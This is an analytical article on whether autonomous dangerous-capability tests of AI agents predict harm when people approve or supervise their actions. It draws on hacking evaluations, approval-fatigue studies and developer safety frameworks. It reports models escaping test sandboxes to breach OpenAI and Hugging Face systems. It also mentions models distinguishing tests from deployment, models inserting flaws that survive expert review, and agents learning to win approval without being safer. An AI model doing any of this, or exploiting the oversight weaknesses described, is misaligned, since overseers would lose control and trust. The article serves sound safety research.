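# Do Tests of Fully Autonomous AI Agents Predict Risk When People Supervise Them?

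## What autonomous tests measure and what approval steps add

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or assisting with a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on new models, often shortly before release, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Many of the tests involve AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. These are usually autonomous evaluations, in which the agent works from start to finish with no person approving, correcting or helping.

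Many products use supervised deployment, in which a person approves, directs, interrupts or reviews the agent's work. A coding agent may ask before it deletes a file, and an office agent may show an employee a payment before sending it. An agent's score when working alone is not a direct measure of the harm to expect from it under supervision, because the person may catch a dangerous step, approve it without reading, or be the one who wants the harm done.

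### How an autonomous evaluation runs

Hacking tests are a clear example of the design. The simplest task used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, is a capture-the-flag challenge. The testers set up a server with a known weakness and hide a string of text, the "flag", on it. The agent has to exploit the weakness, find the string and return it, and grading only requires comparing that string with the flag. A cyber range is a larger task in which the agent has to find its own way through a simulated network of many machines. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, and the score is the share of steps that the agent completes.

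*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run. The testers place the model in a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. They give the model a command line and the Python programming language inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems. The model reasons about the task, issues a command, reads the output and continues. When the record of the run grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. If the agent gives a wrong answer, it receives an automatic message suggesting that it refine the answer or try something quite different. The run ends when the agent succeeds or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limit was 50 million tokens per attempt for AISI's 71 capture-the-flag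 tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones. Each model attempted every task five times, because the same model may solve a task once and fail the next time.

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described a variant of AISI's hacking tests in which a tester gives the agent a hint between commands, instead of the automatic prompt to carry on. This gives the institute a qualitative idea of how close the agent is to a solution, but no score that it could compare across models.

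Testers mostly leave people out, partly because including them takes more time and work. AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release, which Ghanem gave as one reason for the institute's early bet on automated tests. A program can grade hundreds or thousands of runs, more than any team of experts could review. Companies are also short of time because they now update models so often. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations built to keep up with more frequent updates, alongside expert-led "deep dives".

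Testing agents without people also makes the results easier to repeat. People differ in skill, get tired, and remember tasks they have already solved. If two models got different scores with different helpers, evaluators could not tell how much of the gap came from the models.

Testers also want to measure the most a model can do on its own, and an expert's hints would obscure that. This maximum is hard to reach even when no people are involved. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million, and the average score rose by about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they hit the 50-million-token limit. For such reasons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*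 treats a one-time capability result as a lower bound.

Autonomous tests can also overstate risk. AISI's ranges are small networks without active defenders, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that such results do not show how well the same skills would work against defended, real-world systems.

### Capability and propensity

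A capability is what a system can do when it tries, while a propensity is how often it does something when it has the chance. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so, which means it has the capability but lacks the propensity.

The hacking tests above measure capability. AISI reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. In a statement quoted by Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, it added that the testers had "explicitly directed" the model to attack and had given it the network access to do so. A high score is therefore evidence of what the model can do on instruction, but hardly any evidence of how often it would attack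 something unprompted while working on a company's website. To measure that, testers give an agent an innocent task, leave a harmful shortcut within reach, and count how often the agent takes it. This kind of test can also run without any person involved, so an "autonomous" test may measure either what an agent can do or how often it does harm unprompted.

Capabilities and tendencies are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities got different results on the same tasks because their tendencies differed. A reckless agent can fail at a task well within its skill, and so can one too averse to risk to act. A low score on a capability test may therefore reflect a tendency that a change of instructions could remove.

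### Forms of supervision

Engineers classified how people and machines divide work long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, it adopts a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names each level after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works with the agent. A consultant offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent reaches a risky step or gets blocked. An observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency stop.

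Risk depends mostly on when a person can intervene. When a person approves each action, the agent pauses before every step of a certain type and waits for a decision. This gives the reviewer the most chances to catch a harmful step, but also the most requests to read. Approving a plan takes one decision at the start and little attention, but the plan won't include a harmful step that the agent adds partway through. With interruption, the agent runs until the person steps in, which only works if someone is watching and the agent is slow enough for a human to react. A person who reviews the work afterwards can undo a bad change to a document, but can't recall an email or restore data that had no backup. A program or a second AI model can do the checking instead of a person at any of these points.

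Bedrock Agents, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that companies use to build their own agents, has two built-in tiers of approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them using an assistant that handles requests for time off. With no approval step, the assistant checks the employee's balance and files the request at once, even if the employee only wanted to know whether the days were available. With user confirmation, the lower tier, the agent pauses and shows the employee the action and its details, and the employee chooses "Confirm" or "Reject". The developer decides which actions need confirmation. In the example, booking, changing or cancelling leave needs it, but looking up a balance does not.

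In the higher tier, called return of control, the agent prepares the action but does not execute it. It sends the details to the surrounding application, which lets the employee edit them in a form and then carries out the final version. An employee who sees that the leave would start on a Sunday can correct the date. But an edit can also invalidate the agent's earlier check. For example, the agent may check a request for three days against a balance of five, and the employee may then change the three to 100. AWS leaves it to the application to refuse the edited request.

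Return of control does not require a person. AWS says in its developer documentation that the application can present the action it receives to a user, run validation, modify the parameters, or reject it. One company using this "human-in-the-loop" feature could therefore have an employee read each request, while another could handle requests with a few lines of code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem when a person does handle approvals.

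### The overseer and the user

Supervision helps only if the supervisor wants to prevent the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, from misalignment, in which the system pursues something its developers did not intend, and from mistakes. It proposes different defences for misuse and misalignment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report*.

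An approval step can prevent harm when an agent makes a mistake or acts on a misaligned goal, because the person approving its actions is an overseer. For example, an engineer who sees that an agent is about to wipe the wrong database can reject the command. Approval protects no one in deliberate misuse, because the person approving is the attacker, who will accept the very actions a victim would want stopped. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who left 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to the AI and themselves approved the step from scouting a target to breaking in. The AI company can still refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban them, but those defences are separate from the approval step.

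Whether the person who approves an agent's actions is a real overseer depends on whether that person wants the harm, not on whether someone else does. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and the agent tries to follow them, the user reading the approval request is both a victim and a real overseer.

Tests for misuse should measure how much the AI adds to what an attacker could have done anyway, which is usually called uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Measured uplift depends heavily on the comparison, which varies between studies. AISI's human uplift studies compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet, according to the glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For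 biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that does not change as AI spreads into everyday software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

An uplift trial needs human participants, a control group and ideally random assignment, so it is harder to run than an autonomous test. Few uplift trials have studied harmful tasks, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* finds that the existing ones, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have small samples and missing controls.

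### Expected harm under an overseer

Company safety policies mostly set thresholds for capabilities, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that a capability is only a source of risk. They calculate risk as a product: how often something triggers a chain of events, times the probability that the whole chain occurs, times the harm at its end. For an agent with an overseer, the same idea gives a simple model:

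expected harm = N × r × (1 − c) × s

- N is the number of tasks that people give the agent in some period, such as a year.
- r is the rate of harmful attempts, the share of tasks in which the agent tries something that would cause harm if nobody stopped it.
- c is the catch rate, the share of those attempts that the reviewer, human or automated, stops.
- s is the average severity of a harmful attempt that goes through, in money, lives or another unit.

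An autonomous test can estimate only r in the formula. This term depends on how often the agent tries the harmful action, which a propensity test estimates, and how often it would succeed, which a capability test estimates. N comes from usage records and c from experiments with reviewers. The value of s depends mostly on what the agent can access, since a coding agent with the password to a hospital's database can do more damage than the same agent in an empty folder.

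Under the formula, agents with the same autonomous test result can cause very different amounts of damage, depending on how many harmful attempts a reviewer catches. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a year, makes a harmful attempt in one task out of 10,000, and does $5,000 of damage each time an attempt gets through. With no reviewer, its 100 attempts cause $500,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches 90% of them reduces the damage to $50,000, and one who catches 30% reduces it only to $350,000.

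The averages can mislead because the same catch rate can allow very different amounts of damage. Suppose nine of ten attempts would each cause $100 of damage and the other would cause $100,000. A reviewer who stops nine of the ten allows $100 of damage if they miss a small one, but $100,000 if they miss the large one. A catch rate is therefore most useful with a record of which attempts the reviewer missed.

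Using r from an autonomous test in this formula also assumes that the agent makes harmful attempts equally often in both settings. That assumption can fail in several ways. An agent that expects a check might hold back, or might propose bolder steps because someone else will decide. A person who corrects the agent early may keep it out of a situation where it would have gone wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, which could make the two rates differ even without an approval step. A model's tendencies are also not fixed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a method for shifting them up and down a scale by rewriting only the model's standing instructions.

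The catch rate, c, determines how much a difference in attempt rates matters. Supervision reduces harm as long as it multiplies the attempt rate by less than 1 ÷ (1 − c). With a 90% catch rate, the agent would have to make ten times as many harmful attempts under supervision to cancel the benefit. With a 30% catch rate, an increase of about 43% would cancel it.

The formula does not carry over to misuse, where the term (1 − c) has no meaning at the approval step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, instead uses the number of attackers, how often they attack, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the resulting harm. AI may raise any of these factors. The link between autonomous test scores and these factors rests on judgment. The researchers asked human experts, and language models standing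 in for experts, to estimate what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would mean for real attackers.

### Three meanings of "predict"

We might use an autonomous test to predict how much harm to expect from an agent in a particular use under supervision, which of several supervised models is the most dangerous, or whether the risk under supervision is growing and how fast. A test can predict one of these well and another badly.

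AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task the model can complete with 80% reliability, measured in hours of a human expert's time. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes the estimates less accurate as measures of absolute ability, but it lets AISI compare models with each other and over time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large token budgets, partly by solving harder tasks, so a fixed low limit may hide some of the progress between generations.

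Autonomous tests can misrank models' risk under supervision, or show the wrong trend, when some models' harmful actions are harder for reviewers to spot than others'. If reviewers caught the same share of harmful attempts from every model, the tests would overstate the level of harm but still get the ranking and trend right. Suppose one model makes two harmful attempts per 10,000 tasks, and reviewers catch 90% of its attempts because they are easy to spot. Another model makes only one per 10,000 tasks, but reviewers catch just half of its attempts. The first model would look twice as dangerous in an autonomous test, but the second would do two and a half times as much harm under supervision, assuming the harmful actions are equally severe.

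A trend can reverse in the same way. If a new generation of a model makes half as many harmful attempts as the last, but its work is harder to check and the catch rate drops from 90% to 70%, the share of attempts that get through triples from 10% to 30%. The autonomous test then shows the danger falling by half, while the harm under supervision rises by half.

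## Four answers to the question, and where they part

There are four main views on whether autonomous tests predict risk under supervision. Some people think the tests overstate the risk, because a supervisor catches much of what the agent gets wrong. Others think the results carry over almost unchanged, because supervisors approve nearly everything. People who worry about misuse add that the tests can understate the risk, because a person can do the parts of a harmful task that the agent can't. And some researchers think testing an agent alone measures something different, so evaluators have to test the person and the AI together.

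Part of the disagreement comes from picturing different people: some have an overseer in mind, and others an attacker.

### Tests overstate risk because people provide a second check

Safety engineers combine several imperfect safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. The psychologist James Reason compared the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which let something through only where their holes line up.

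*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. LabSafety Bench concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a researcher in the laboratory is also looking for hazards, so a hazard goes unnoticed only if both the researcher and the AI miss it.

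In Radpour's example, the AI checks the person's work. An approval step reverses the roles, but the case for a second check is similar. An agent's mistake causes harm only if the person approves it, and people and AI models tend to make different mistakes. A researcher may overlook a hazard when tired, or stop noticing a risk after months of routine work. A language model doesn't get tired, but it may not know that a database labelled "test" holds real customer records. If their mistakes differ, even a mediocre reviewer will catch many of the agent's mistakes, and a test that counts every harmful attempt as harm will overstate the risk.

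Radpour illustrates the benefit with a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. Both miss the same hazard only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), so together they catch 94%. If the researcher is tired and spots only half the hazards, the pair still catches 85%. Even an AI with 60% accuracy, well below the threshold, would cut the share of hazards missed by the rested researcher from 20% to 8%.

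Multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that one party's mistake makes the other's neither more nor less likely. The errors are correlated if both parties tend to make mistakes on the same cases. For example, a misleading file name might fool both the agent and the engineer who reviews its command.

Correlation can remove most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 database tasks, each with a hidden hazard, and proposes a harmful command in 300 of them. A reviewer who did the same tasks alone would miss the hazard in 200. The number of harmful commands that get through depends on how far those mistakes overlap:

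| How the mistakes overlap | Harmful commands that get through | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer never misses a hazard that the agent missed | 0 | 100% |
| The errors are independent | 60 | 80% |
| The reviewer misses half of the hazards that the agent missed | 150 | 50% |
| All of the reviewer's misses are hazards that the agent also missed | 200 | 33% |
| The reviewer simply trusts the agent | 300 | 0% |

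An autonomous test would count 300 harmful commands in every row. It would overstate the harm by a factor of 5 if the errors were independent, and by a factor of 1.5 if all the reviewer's misses fell on the agent's mistakes. It would be exactly right in the last row, because the reviewer has stopped using the skill that would have caught 80% of the hazards.

The general formula for the probability that both miss a hazard is:

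probability that both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the error rates of the agent and the reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 30% and 20%, a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from 6% to about 7.8%. Correlation matters far more when errors are rare. If the agent and the reviewer each miss 1% of hazards and their errors are independent, both will miss the same hazard once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.1, both will miss it about once in 900 cases, or 11 times as often. Multiplying error rates is therefore least reliable for rare, severe failures, which are the main focus of dangerous-capability evaluations.

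Radpour recognises this problem and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, giving the example of people who "defer uncritically to incorrect AI outputs". Radpour expects errors to stay mostly uncorrelated when the AI acts as an adviser or auditor, but this is harder to expect of approval steps, where the person sees the agent's proposal, often with a confident explanation, before forming a view.

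### Results carry over because approval is mostly nominal

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Their argument gives the best reason to think that the results of autonomous tests carry over to supervised agents, though they don't set out to defend those tests. If reviewers catch almost nothing, the harm under supervision is close to what it would be with no reviewer.

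Their argument begins with the user, who has to oversee the agent. Developers and regulators tell users to review an agent's work and prevent harm, but products rarely give them the means to do this well. While trying to get a job done, the user also has to grant permissions, judge whether each step is safe and accurate, and foresee its possible consequences.

Agents also produce plans, commands, reasoning and results faster than any reviewer can examine them. Users may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent wears down the attention and skill that the job requires.

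Training could make the problem worse over time. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an AI system did well. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, and training on that approval rewards the smooth writing whether or not the plan was sound. Later versions could then become better at getting approval without becoming safer. In terms of the formula above, reviewers would miss a larger share of the agent's mistakes.

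Anthropic has acted on a similar concern. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that repeated approval leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 93% of the requests. Some turn off permission checks altogether, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The company therefore built an "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether to allow risky actions.

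The 93% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. A high acceptance rate may mean that people aren't reading the requests, or that there is little to reject. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.99% of all requests. The catch rate depends on what people do with the harmful requests, which the overall acceptance rate doesn't measure.

The design of Anthropic's classifier is also relevant to correlated errors. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. A human reviewer who relies on the agent's account of its own work lacks this protection.

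People who think tests overstate risk might argue that users will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues respond that search engines return results for people to assess, whereas agents take actions that people have to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They don't think better explanations and logs would solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead.

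Mitchell and colleagues still see value in human review, and so does Anthropic. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testers can't list every way a flexible agent might fail, so someone has to oversee it while it runs. They want developers to repair oversight, for instance by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, which would make reviewers' errors less dependent on the agent's. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The claim that results carry over therefore applies to approval as people usually practise it, and it could fail where people review carefully.

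### Tests understate risk because people fill the agent's gaps

An agent working alone fails if it can't complete a necessary step. A person can do that step and then hand the work back. Someone planning an attack might do physical work, such as handling materials or installing a device. They might also judge which of the agent's ideas is worth pursuing, or restart the agent after a failure. They can also use several models at once and give one model a step that another refused or failed to do.

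Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and an agent completes each with 90% probability. Alone, it finishes the task about 35% of the time. If a person corrects half of its failures at each step, the success rate per step rises to 95% and the overall rate to about 60%. If one of the steps required physical work, the agent alone would always fail. If a person did that step and succeeded half the time, while the agent did the other nine without help, the pair would finish the task about 19% of the time.

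In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make this point about misuse. They regard tests of whether AI could help someone design a bioweapon as tests of a human-AI team, and say that "focusing on the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks".

A trial with human participants may still understate what a determined attacker could do with more practice and better tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in a post that such trials measure a combination of the model's best performance and the participants' skill at using it. Many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

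But a person who uses AI badly may do worse than the AI would alone, for example by ignoring a correct suggestion or interrupting a plan that was working. The strongest version of this answer is therefore that autonomous tests *can* understate risk, especially when a task includes steps that the agent can't do but an ordinary person can.

Including a person also limits the scale of an attack. In the ten-step example, an attacker who works on one target with the agent's help succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who leaves agents running against 100 targets would expect about 35 successes, though each attempt is less likely to work. What an agent can do alone may matter most if the danger comes from the number of attacks, but the help it gives a capable person may matter more if one success would be catastrophic, as with some biological weapons.

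### The person and the AI need testing together

The argument for testing people and AI together is that, in many products, neither works alone. Testing each separately doesn't show how the person will respond to the AI's suggestions, when they will overrule it, or whether they will notice its mistakes. In the database example, the same two error rates were compatible with anything from 0 to 300 harmful commands. Kulveit and colleagues add that making an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse if people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

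Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried that tests of AI against people push developers to replace workers instead of helping them, but their argument applies to safety too. They don't want to abandon tests of AI alone, which they say answer "a different question". Self-driving cars, for example, need thorough tests of the driving system itself. They also share the road with human drivers, and some expect a person to take over when the system reaches its limits. The paper proposes three tiers of evaluation:

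1. Tests of the AI alone provide a fast, cheap screen for basic capabilities.
2. Tests with simulated people, usually AI models that stand in for users, let developers try out different ways of working together at moderate cost.
3. Tests with real participants, which are slower and more expensive, provide the evidence needed for systems close to deployment.

The middle tier has a serious weakness for studying approval. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, cognitive biases and the variety of real people. These factors matter most if approval fails in the way Mitchell and colleagues describe. A simulated reviewer that reads its thousandth request as carefully as its first could make an approval step look much safer than it is.

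Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real software problems and comparing four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. When a person supervises an agent's decisions, they would measure how many errors the person catches and whether the person stays attentive. Radpour likewise wants evaluators to measure how often the person and the AI together detect a hazard, how much their errors overlap, and whether people act on the AI's warnings. Someone can therefore believe that tests of autonomous agents overstate risk and still want tests of people and AI together, which would show how large the overstatement is.

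The main objections are that including people takes extra time and makes results noisier, which are the same reasons testers already leave them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers know how to design experiments with human participants, and that not every version of a model needs the third tier.

The post from METR suggests a similar compromise, which is to run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. The compromise only works if a company can still respond to a bad result after release. It can strengthen the safeguards on a model that it hosts itself, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

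### What developers' safety frameworks assume

A safety framework is a company's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous and what safeguards it needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies a shared aim of testing models without underestimating their full capabilities. A reviewer who blocks the agent's actions during a test would work against that aim.

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's evaluations aim to estimate the "full capability" an attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. The framework doesn't give a separate reason for leaving out human approval, but the same reasoning applies, since an attacker would not install a cautious overseer.

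OpenAI also measures capabilities and safeguards separately. In the framework's change log, OpenAI calls rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place a "flawed approach" and says it now assesses each safeguard and how well it works. A dangerous test result therefore means that OpenAI needs evidence that its safeguards will prevent the harm, not that it expects the same amount of harm from the finished product.

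Some of OpenAI's thresholds explicitly concern what a model can do without people. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. A test in which a person guided the model could not have established this. For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, the lower "High" level depends on how much a model helps a novice. A model can reach the Critical level either by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or by completing the work without human intervention.

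Testing without the usual safeguards can also cause harm, whether or not the results predict the risk from supervised products. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes tests in which the company's models ran "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

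The *Preparedness Framework* includes human approval among its possible safeguards against a misaligned model. In this safeguard, the "system forces human approval of agent actions", either by default or only when an automated monitor raises a concern. If people have to handle the monitor's warnings, the suggested evidence is empirical studies in which users with relevant expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". An approval button alone would not meet this demanding standard. But the standard concerns people's responses to warnings, and the framework does not suggest a corresponding study of people who approve routine requests all day. OpenAI also presents the list of safeguards as illustrative, not as a checklist for every launch.

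OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users include human reviewers, who handle suspicious requests that automated systems have not blocked. An attacker has no control over the reviewers' decisions. The safeguards don't include asking malicious users to approve the model's actions.

For misaligned models, the framework also accepts evidence that a model can't carry out a harmful plan autonomously. A low autonomous score is more reassuring here than for misuse, because a misaligned model usually lacks a willing human partner. The model might still trick someone into helping, and OpenAI includes such manipulation in its definition of long-range autonomy.

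OpenAI has since put more emphasis on other safeguards. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's approach as a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a level of loss-of-control risk at which a model can insert "subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". Requiring expert approval won't stop flaws that experts can't find, which is one reason not to depend on approval alone.

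Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates what a model can do from "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", on which the company promises regular reports. For AI systems that might sabotage important work, the policy's recommended safeguards include restricting what they can access, reviewing their code and monitoring their behaviour. It does not list a user's approval of each action among these safeguards. The policy also calls for evidence about whether the models are able and inclined to cause such harm.

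This is consistent with using approval steps in ordinary products, because the frameworks concern much larger harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A user's approval may be a useful defence against deleting a file but a poor one against harm on that scale.

### Five factual questions

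More than one of the four answers could be right, since an approval step might work well in one product and badly in another. Which answer fits a particular case depends on five factual questions:

- **Do people catch harmful actions?** If they catch most of them, autonomous tests overstate the harm from mistakes and misalignment. If they catch few, the results carry over almost unchanged. The catch rate has to come from the mistakes that agents actually make, since a reviewer who finds obvious errors may miss the ones that also fooled the agent.
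- **Does their attention last?** A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions in the first hour may catch far fewer after months of routine approvals. Short experiments would then make supervision look safer than it is.
- **Is supervision present?** A reviewer can't stop an action that never reaches them. If people review only a quarter of an agent's harmful attempts and catch 80% of those, the overall catch rate is just 20%.
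- **Do a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone?** If they do better at harmful tasks, autonomous tests understate the risk of misuse. If the difference varies widely between tasks and people, no simple correction to the AI's own score will work, and the case for joint tests becomes stronger.
- **Does the agent behave the same in both settings?** Even a perfect measurement of the catch rate won't make an autonomous result accurate if the agent attempts more harmful actions, or different ones, when it expects a person to check its work.

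## How often people stop a harmful action when asked

Researchers can measure a catch rate by mixing a harmful request in with ordinary ones and counting how many people reject it. Two experiments reported in 2026 did this. In one, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, and in the other, they stopped about six in ten actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

### Dangerous commands in a coding session

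Anthropic ran its experiment before making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

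Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic found that the auto mode classifier would block 89% of them.

Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped. The other figures follow by subtraction:

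| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance could account for an error of only about two percentage points in the 13.6%.

The table also shows that the testers' and the classifier's errors overlapped more than they would have by chance. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they rejected only 6. The correlation is weak, at about 0.09, but it removes most of the small benefit the testers could have added. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. In Radpour's laboratory example, a second check helped a great deal because the researcher and the AI were both fairly good at spotting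 hazards. The testers caught only one command in seven, so they had much less to add.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares people who met the command early with others who met it late. People who click through prompts quickly may also get through more of them, which would explain some of the decline. Either way, the 13.6% average depends on session length, and longer sessions would probably have lowered it.

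### Overreach in everyday tasks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment measuring how often people supervising an AI assistant stopped overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The assistant handled email, travel, payments and personal data. Yan preregistered the outcomes, exclusions and main analyses before collecting the data.

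The participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each received $10 and followed the same simulated day, in which the assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

- **Approval of every action:** 34 participants allowed or denied all 18 actions as they came up.
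- **Automated screening:** A model let eight routine actions go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. This group had 44 participants.
- **User-written rules:** 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Under an "ask" rule, the participant still had to decide on each action when it came up.

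Yan received 121 complete submissions and removed eight under preregistered criteria based on how long people took and how they answered the survey. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because after the initial random assignment Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules, to bring its size closer to the others. The result was similar without these extra people.

The main finding was that writing rules in advance gave weaker protection. The group with rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for the group that approved every action and 54% for the group with automated screening. After adjustment, the rules group was 20.1 points below the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap from the screening group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

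Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving themselves to decide case by case. Those rules prompted them about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

The most relevant comparison with Anthropic's testers is the group that reviewed every action. Its members approved 96 of 238 overreach actions (40.3%) and caught the other 59.7%. They also allowed 94% of the actions that the tasks required, so they were not simply refusing everything.

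The approval rates varied a lot between actions:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated screening | User-written rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
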